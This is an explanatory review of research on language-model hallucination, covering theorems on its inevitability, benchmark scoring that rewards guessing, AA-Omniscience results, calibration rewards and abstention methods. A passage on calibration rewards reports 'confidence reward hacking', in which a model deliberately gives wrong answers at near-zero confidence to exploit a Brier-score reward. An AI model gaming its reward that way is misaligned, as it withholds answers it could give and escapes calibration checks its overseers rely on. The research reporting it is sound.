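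### Matching the wording to the confidence

A model can give an answer and say how sure it is, instead of either answering flatly or not answering. Yona and colleagues call this *faithful uncertainty* if the wording matches the model's internal confidence in that answer. They measure confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and calculating the share of answers that don't contradict the original. In the Australian example, three of the ten answers contradict "Canberra", so the confidence is 0.7.

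They then measure *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give to the claim based only on its wording. In practice, a language model estimates this. For a reply that makes one claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

The following table assumes that a reader takes a plain statement as certain and "probably" as a probability of 70%.

| Ten sampled answers | Reply | Confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
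|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | "It is Canberra" | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 Canberra, 2 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | "It is probably Canberra" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 Sydney | "It is Sydney" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The reply in the last row is wrong but gets a perfect score because its wording accurately reflects the model's confidence. The measure compares the reply with the model's other answers rather than with the facts, so it cannot detect a confident mistake. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that the only way to correct them is to give the model more knowledge.

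This limitation also makes the goal more achievable, because developers can compare a model's wording with its repeated answers without knowing which answers are true. But current models are not good at matching the two. On a version of the measure where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to confidence and 1 means perfect agreement, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

A model that expresses uncertainty would give many of the right answers that a stricter system withholds. A user could accept a 60% chance of being right on a trivia question but check medical advice before acting on it. The model would still make errors, but Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a suitably hedged wrong answer doesn't count as one. How much harm hedging prevents depends on whether users notice the hedge and act on it.

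Training a model to hedge correctly is also difficult. A fixed set of training examples might teach it to express doubt about a fact it has since learned. It might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of using its internal confidence. Later training on human preferences can make models overconfident again. Some users may dislike constant hedging, though a model could flag only the date or line of code it is unsure about.

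The same confidence signal could help a model decide when to search. Yona and colleagues argue that access to a search engine makes this ability more important, because current systems often search for facts they could already supply. But the signal would not prompt a search if the model answered "Sydney" all ten times.

Asking a second model would catch some of these mistakes, but not all. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on past share prices, and both were right more than 90% of the time. They were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

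## What the theorems on hallucination prove

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*. These are models fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. Yet many readers take several mathematical papers as proof that some errors will always go undetected, even if better probes and second opinions catch more of them. *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library guide from Illinois Tech, calls hallucinations "inevitable" and lists the Kalai paper among its sources.

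### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues ask whether a base model would make errors even if all its training text were true. A model that only repeats training documents or always replies "I don't know" would not, but it would poorly imitate the full range of human text. To find out whether a model that imitates this range well would make errors, they compare writing statements with judging them.

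Suppose there are *V* valid statements and *E* plausible but false ones. In the judging test, half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If the model would write a statement with probability above 1/*E*, that counts as judging it valid. Otherwise, it counts as judging it false. The theorem is

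error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *V*/*E* − δ.

δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of real text above it. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a weak measure of calibration. Calibration here means that the model's output resembles real text, not that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model classifies a false statement as valid, it generates that statement with probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice the statement's 1/(2*E*) share of the test. If the model classifies some valid statements as false, and these make up 30% of real text, they make up 15% of the test. Apart from the difference δ, 30% of the model's output must then also be statements at or below the cut-off of 1/*E*. Valid statements can account for at most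 *V*/*E* of the output in this group, because each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The rest of the 30% must be false statements.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, but real text about it would always give the date. A model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date's probability falls below it. All the dates are therefore classified as wrong, including the right one, which makes up half the test, so the error rate on the test is 50%. The valid replies are the right date and "I don't know", and δ is zero, so the theorem gives a writing error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

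A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but this does not contradict the theorem. Real text would give a date, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on errors falls below zero. Pretraining discourages such replies because it tends to make δ small. If a model puts too much or too little of its probability above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would fit the training text better. Later training optimizes for other things and can make δ large.

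### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples, but training on a thousand people's birthdays does not help it predict someone else's.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Removing one mention at random then has a 20% chance of removing a person's birthday from the text entirely. So the next new mention has about a 20% chance of being a birthday the model has never seen. This method of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing. Hallucinations come mainly from facts that never appeared in the training text, and the facts that appeared once provide an estimate of how common the missing ones are.

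For facts of this kind, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of training examples that are one-offs, *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of examples. If δ is zero, the birthday example gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With only a million mentions, the same formula guarantees just 8%. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. It also shows that the bound is close to the best possible, because some calibrated model has an error rate of only slightly more than *s*.

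The bound does not cover facts that appear many times, and models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. But they have often invented books and articles, even though real ones usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. An extreme case is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "She" or "He" that determines the answer is too far back. If the two versions are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

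### Why exams reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, so the theorems on pretraining do not explain why released models still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

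Only one of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing.

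The mathematics proves that guessing is the best policy when the only goal is a high test score. It does not show how much hallucination the tests cause. The tests plausibly contribute, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by test scores, but Kalai and colleagues do not check this by training models under different scoring rules.

### A penalty for wrong answers

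The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining earns 0, answering with confidence *p* earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

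At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) Answering at 75% confidence then scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, the same as abstaining. The table gives the average score for answering at other confidence levels.

| Confidence in the answer | *t* = 0, no penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
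| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalising errors is an old idea, used in some school examinations. The proposal is new in telling the model the penalty, so that it doesn't have to guess how cautious to be, and in adding the penalty to mainstream benchmarks instead of creating more specialised tests of hallucination.

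The *Nature* version examines how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell below shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
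| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowers every model's score. A penalty of 1 reverses this even when the model is not told about it, so the penalty itself accounts for most of the change. The small gains in the "No penalty, stated" column come from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

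Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. A model that does well on tests that state one might still misjudge how serious an error would be in an ordinary conversation. Experiments are needed to show whether models obey a stated penalty at all, and the next section covers them.

### Calibrated models and new statements

The theorem about one-off facts extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). That result applies to a model that writes without a prompt and cannot abstain. If the model is calibrated, its hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in training. The proof assumes that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

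Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should rate "sandwich" as likely after "tuna", because people often write such sentences. A model that generates them as often as people do will mostly invent lunches that nobody ate. Good prediction therefore conflicts with truthful writing, but they warn that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They expect later training to reduce hallucination but make models less calibrated.

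Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*, under nearly the same assumptions, that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. If at most one in a thousand unseen statements is true, and the model cannot tell which, then on average at least 99.9% of its new statements will be false. This holds whether the model spreads its probability over many new statements or concentrates it on one, so the only sure way to avoid these errors is never to state anything new.

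This conclusion depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model may never have seen "572 < 120523", but it can work out that this is true and that the reverse is false. A model that can look up a fact or run a proof checker also has a way to separate true new statements from false ones. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping the model from saying new things.

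### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different kind of argument, called *diagonalisation*. They list all the models in some class and all possible questions. They then define a "truth" whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, whose answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
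|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. If an answer can be any piece of text, the correct answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, because finitely many models cannot give every possible answer. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions. More training does not help, because the list includes each model at every stage of its training.

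The theorem is correct, but it is weak evidence about real models. The proof constructs a truth solely to contradict the models on the list, and nothing connects that truth to birthdays, medicine or any other subject people ask about. Xu and colleagues also count any departure from the single correct output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is an error unless it is the correct output. If abstaining were always acceptable, a model that always abstained would never hallucinate.

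Later papers draw equally broad conclusions from similar arguments. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls hallucination inevitable for any learning system that works in open-ended domains. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a sentence it cannot generate. The paper counts silence or refusal as failing the task, though most people would call a refusal the right response.

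Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. For example, a model that gets every question longer than a million characters wrong makes infinitely many errors, but people hardly ever ask such questions. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as desired, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the questions will be.

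This reply refutes the claim that diagonalisation explains everyday hallucinations, but it is less reassuring in practice than it may seem. The proof assumes no pattern in the answers, so the training data would have to cover nearly every question that people are likely to ask. Real data does not cover that much, which is why one-off facts are common.

### What a system loses by abstaining

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) examines systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". Abstaining on everything avoids all errors, so Imamura asks how many questions such a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly. For a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program that always replies can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest.

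To see why, suppose that such a program, F, exists. Write another program, D, that runs F on the statement "D outputs 0". D outputs 1 if F returns "yes", and 0 if F returns "no" or abstains. If F returns "yes", a record of D's run refutes the statement, so F should have returned "no". If F returns "no" or abstains, the record proves the statement, so F should have returned "yes". F fails in both cases, so no such program can exist.

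An error-free system must therefore abstain on some questions that have provable answers. This limits which questions the system can answer without forcing it to give false answers. The limit applies to every computer program, including language models, but disappears in narrower areas, such as arithmetic without multiplication. A program can also avoid it by searching for proofs without a deadline, but then it may never reply.

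A similar trade-off affects systems that generate examples instead of answering questions. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies consistency (producing only valid outputs) and breadth (producing the full range of them). Kalai and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or miss some valid ones.

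For example, suppose that either every whole number is valid or all but one are, and a generator receives only valid examples. It could always output a number larger than any it has received. Once it has received a number above the forbidden one, it makes no more errors, but it never outputs the smaller numbers missing from its examples. If it did, it might output the forbidden number, because any number it has not yet received could be forbidden. Feedback would remove this difficulty, since the generator could treat every number as valid until someone reported an error.

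### Can a flexible system know its gaps?

None of these theorems rules out a flexible system that recognises what it does not know. They differ on whether a system can avoid errors by abstaining, and on what it would lose by doing so.

| Result | Can it avoid errors by abstaining? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Yes | Close imitation of the training text |
| Kalai and Vempala | Not covered, but models that are not calibrated escape the bound | Calibration |
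| Das and Srivastava | Yes, or by repeating its training text | All new statements, including true ones |
| Xu and colleagues | No, because abstaining usually counts as an error | Does not apply |
| Imamura | Yes | Answers to some provable or refutable statements |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Not covered, but it can produce a narrower range | Some valid outputs |

Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, could correctly answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and output "I don't know" for everything else. This refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but such a system is far less flexible than a language model.

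In the birthday example, the theorem permits a system that makes no errors because it gives every birthday that appeared in its training text and abstains on the other 20% of questions. If real text always gives a date, δ is also 20%, which cancels the 20% from one-off facts and reduces the bound to zero. A simple list could do this, but the theorem also allows it in a language model that could tell which birthdays it had learned. Current confidence signals discriminate weakly, which suggests that such a model is hard to build.

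In formal mathematics, a language model connected to Lean can already propose a theorem that nobody has stated before, present it only if Lean accepts the proof, and otherwise abstain. Imamura's theorem implies that it will miss some provable statements. For facts about the world, even a perfect memory of the training text would not prevent errors, because the text contains mistakes. A system that knew exactly which birthdays it had read would still repeat a wrong date from the text with full confidence.

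## Training and testing models to say they do not know

Researchers can test whether models abstain when they lack a fact by asking obscure questions and telling the models they may decline. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a large test of this kind. On it, the most knowledgeable models still often guess when they should decline. Researchers have tried to correct this by training models to abstain, adding a separate program that withholds doubtful answers, and stating in the question the penalty for a wrong answer.

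### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

The first version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers checked them against models from many companies to make sure they were hard. Error rates on the test are therefore higher than on ordinary questions. The models cannot search the web or use other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

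Another language model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. A reply of "25" is graded as partly right and "28.0" as wrong. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value, that counts as declining to answer.

If a model gets *c* questions right, *p* partly right and *i* wrong, and declines *a*, the three main measures are

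accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 5 partly right and 15 wrong, and declines 30. Its accuracy is 50% and its net score is 35. Its hallucination rate is 30%, because it gave wrong answers to 15 of the 50 questions it did not get fully right. Of the 70 questions it answered, it got only 15 (21%) wrong.

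This definition is easy to misread. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% in December 2025, but TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this did not mean 91% of its answers were false. If a model with that rate got half the questions right, it would give wrong answers to about 45% of them.

The net score applies the penalty of 1 from the previous section, so a model that declined every question would score zero. When the test launched, that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were slightly more accurate, both at 39%, but they gave wrong answers to 64% and 81%, respectively, of the questions they did not get right.

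### The scores in December 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 removes questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrects some that were ambiguous or wrong, and adds new ones. Models scored two points lower on it, on average, than on the first version. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the revised test has 3,000 private questions, and each model answers each one once.

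Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between these figures is the share of wrong answers, about 12%. The model did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

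The same calculation gives Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader in 2025, a hallucination rate of about 49%. The top net score has therefore risen by more than 60 points, but the leading model is no less likely to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The questions have changed, and those that Fable 5.2 still misses may be unusually misleading. Even so, the result fits Yona and colleagues' argument that models have improved mainly by learning more facts.

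Google's newest models decline to answer more often. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the revised test, both about 4%. The next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports more detailed figures for Argon on the original questions, with an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 15% and a net score of 42. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63%, a hallucination rate of 51% and a net score of 43. The table converts these figures into answers per 100 questions and shows what each model would score with a penalty of 3 if it gave the same answers.

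| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, first version | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 15% | 13% | 42 | about 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra, first version | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 23% | 43 | about 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% | 67 | about 43 |

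Argon and Astra score almost the same when an error loses one point, but Argon is far ahead when an error loses three. On these figures, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is nearly four times Argon's, yet about the same share of its answers are wrong. Fable 5.2 answers many more questions correctly, so it has fewer left to get wrong.

Argon's 15% is far below the 91% of Gemini 3 Flash nine months earlier, but Flash was a smaller, cheaper type of model, so the difference does not show the effect of a single change in training. Argon's accuracy was also five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of the larger type. A more cautious model would probably lose some right answers, though Argon may also know less. The further drop from 15% to 4% came with the revised questions. Correcting them may explain part of the drop, because a right answer counts as a hallucination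 if the answer key is wrong.

### Why a low hallucination rate proves little

A model can lower its hallucination rate without being able to recognise its errors. Suppose it answers every question and is right 60% of the time. If it then declines nine questions in ten at random, it gives 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate falls from 100% to 4/94, or about 4%, the same as Argon's. But 40% of its answers are still wrong, and its net score is 2.

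A small model could reach a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. For example, a model that got 5% of the questions right, got 7.6% wrong and declined the rest would have the same 8% rate as LFM3-1.7B, although most of the answers it gave would be wrong. LFM3-1.7B's rate is therefore hard to interpret without its accuracy.

Other models' net scores imply upper limits on the Gemini models' accuracy. When the revised test launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest net score, 48. Argon was also tested, so it scored 48 or less, which at a hallucination rate of 4% means an accuracy of at most about 50%. Carbon's accuracy can be at most about 65%, because settings of Fable 5.2 hold the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64.

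Argon seems to choose which questions to decline, not merely to decline more of them. On the first version, about 87% of the answers it gave were correct. Random refusals would not change that percentage, so a model that refused at random would need to know about 87% of all the answers to match this. Even Astra got only 63% right. These figures are not enough to calculate Argon's AUROC, because they leave out how many of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

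A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns something. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%. It would still give wrong answers to 12% of the questions, but the share it didn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12 out of 21) to 60% (12 out of 20). Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the opposite of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so learning those answers would slightly lower Fable 5.2's overall score.

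*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives an example of how differences in coverage, the share of questions a model answers, can make comparisons misleading. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might be just as reliable if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Comparing them at equal coverage requires a confidence score for each answer, which a table of final grades does not include.

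### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence along with its answer. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines which rewards give the model an incentive both to answer as well as it can and to report its confidence honestly.

One scheme, which they credit to Damani and colleagues, gives a model that states confidence *c* a reward of

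1 − (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right, and −*c*² if it is wrong.

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals its true chance of being right, *p*. The average reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

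The scheme combines one point for a right answer with a penalty called the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right and 0 for wrong). The point for a right answer matters because, with the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer it knew was wrong, state a confidence near zero and receive almost no penalty. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt at an easier and a harder question, and for a deliberately wrong answer.

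| Reward scheme | Honest attempt, 80% chance of being right | Honest attempt, 40% chance of being right | Deliberately wrong, confidence near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | 0 |
| One point minus the Brier penalty | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |
| One point minus twice the Brier penalty | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0 |

With a double penalty, it is worth the model's while to try the easier question but not the harder one. In general, this scheme rewards deliberate errors whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues found that this selective cheating can occur in training on practical question sets, and that schemes designed to prevent it resisted it.

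In confidence reward hacking, a model may give a wrong answer even when it could give the right one, which makes the problem different from hallucination. The model's stated confidence would still be accurate, because it gives near-zero confidence to an answer that is wrong. Calibration tests would therefore not detect the problem, and developers would also have to check whether the model had started to fail questions it could answer before.

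These rewards are closely related to the exam penalties in the previous section. Stating a confidence of 70% is like agreeing to answer in every exam that requires less than 70% confidence and abstain in every exam that requires more. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the scores from all those exams gives a reward under which a model does best by stating its true confidence, however the exams are weighted. The combined Brier scheme is one such average, with more weight on the exams that require less confidence.

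They also show how to choose a reward that punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Under either reward, a model still scores best by reporting its confidence honestly, but one that has not learned to be perfectly honest will tend to err in the direction that is punished less. The models in their experiments generally did so. A developer of a medical system might prefer the reward that punishes overconfidence more.

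### Training the model or filtering its answers

A simpler kind of training rewards the decision to answer or abstain. TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method examined in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. A separate *selector* can instead withhold any answer whose confidence score is too low, without changing the model.

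The paper compares the two at equal coverage, where a lower error rate can come only from better answers or from better choices about which answers to withhold. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong and must decline 30. If 24 of those 30 answers would have been wrong, 16 errors remain among the other 70, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects 7 of those 16 errors, the rate falls to 13%, although the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

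TruthRL's advantage came mainly from better answers. Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model had got wrong. A selector using semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, achieved 84.6%. A selector using a weaker score, based on the probability of the answer's wording, achieved 59.5%, so a comparison with that selector alone would have greatly overstated how well TruthRL abstains.

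The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and afterwards added a selector, which was a probe of the model's internal activity. At equal coverage, this combination's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat two other methods of training abstention by 8.1 and 9.4 points. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but retraining the probe on the new model largely made up for this.

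A selector also lets a developer change how cautious a system is without retraining the model, for example by raising the threshold for answering medical questions and lowering it for trivia. By contrast, TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B, an open model. They asked the model to answer only when its chance of being right was above a threshold *t*, either 65% or 85%. A right answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t*, and abstaining earned nothing. This is the penalty rule from the previous section with every score multiplied by 1 − *t*.

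They ran four versions of reinforcement learning three times each, using 504 trivia questions. For the selector, they trained a copy of the model to judge whether an answer was right, using four of the original model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The baseline used P(True), the model's own judgement of its answer, calibrated on separate questions. The table shows averages over the two thresholds for 2,000 new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA.

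| Method | Average score | Questions answered | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Calibrated P(True) | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | none given |

The selector answered more questions than P(True) and made fewer errors. At the 65% threshold, where both answered about 40% of the questions, 23.0% of P(True)'s answers were wrong, compared with 16.2% of the selector's. At 85%, P(True) released only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector released about 420, of which 11.3% were wrong. The selector's AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True). Recalibrating P(True) with the selector's training data made almost no difference, so the gain came from learning a better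 score and not merely from having more labelled answers.

All four versions of reinforcement learning worked far better than telling the original model the threshold. But the effect of each change to the training varied between runs, and one change helped in two runs and hurt in the third, so Terven and colleagues could not show that any change helped consistently. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took nearly 24 hours in total, compared with less than two for training the three selectors. The methods used different amounts of data and computation, so the results do not show that selectors are always better.

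In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of replies to each question, and training favours those that earn more than the rest. One difficulty is that the threshold can't affect what the model learns unless at least one reply in the group is an abstention. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowers the reward for a right answer from 0.35 to 0.15 and for a wrong one from −0.65 to −0.85. If every reply attempts an answer, each loses 0.2 and the differences between them stay the same.

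### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

Kalai and colleagues proposed telling models the penalty for an error, but this works only if models adjust their behaviour to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether they do, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and several other models with up to 32 billion. Moon asked short factual questions and told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold, and that abstaining would earn that percentage of the marks for a right answer. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

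Moon then added one line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At the 75% threshold, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The threshold itself had almost no effect, as the following abstention rates show, so an evaluator who reported only this increase might wrongly conclude that the models had learned to follow the rule.

| Model | No rule or added line | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 50%, with the added line | Threshold 90%, with the added line |
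|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Average of the 12 main versions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often at 90% as at 50%. Without the added line, the 12 main versions on average abstained less often at 90% than at 50%. Some declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which makes sense only if the stated threshold changed the model's confidence in the answer. In the worst case, this reversal occurred on 40% of the questions.

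One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed the 12 main versions one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored an average of 0.037. Some relied partly on their own judgement of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the score reflects more than their ability to follow the threshold. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but the table shows that this ability hardly affected their decisions about ordinary questions.

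Larger commercial models respond more to the threshold. In Moon's summary of the trial by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But they were still not cautious enough, and at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than a policy of always abstaining.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds, using examples at 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at the 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. A second model, trained at four thresholds instead of two, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It was also trained on more examples, and Moon trained only one such model, so it is unclear which change helped.

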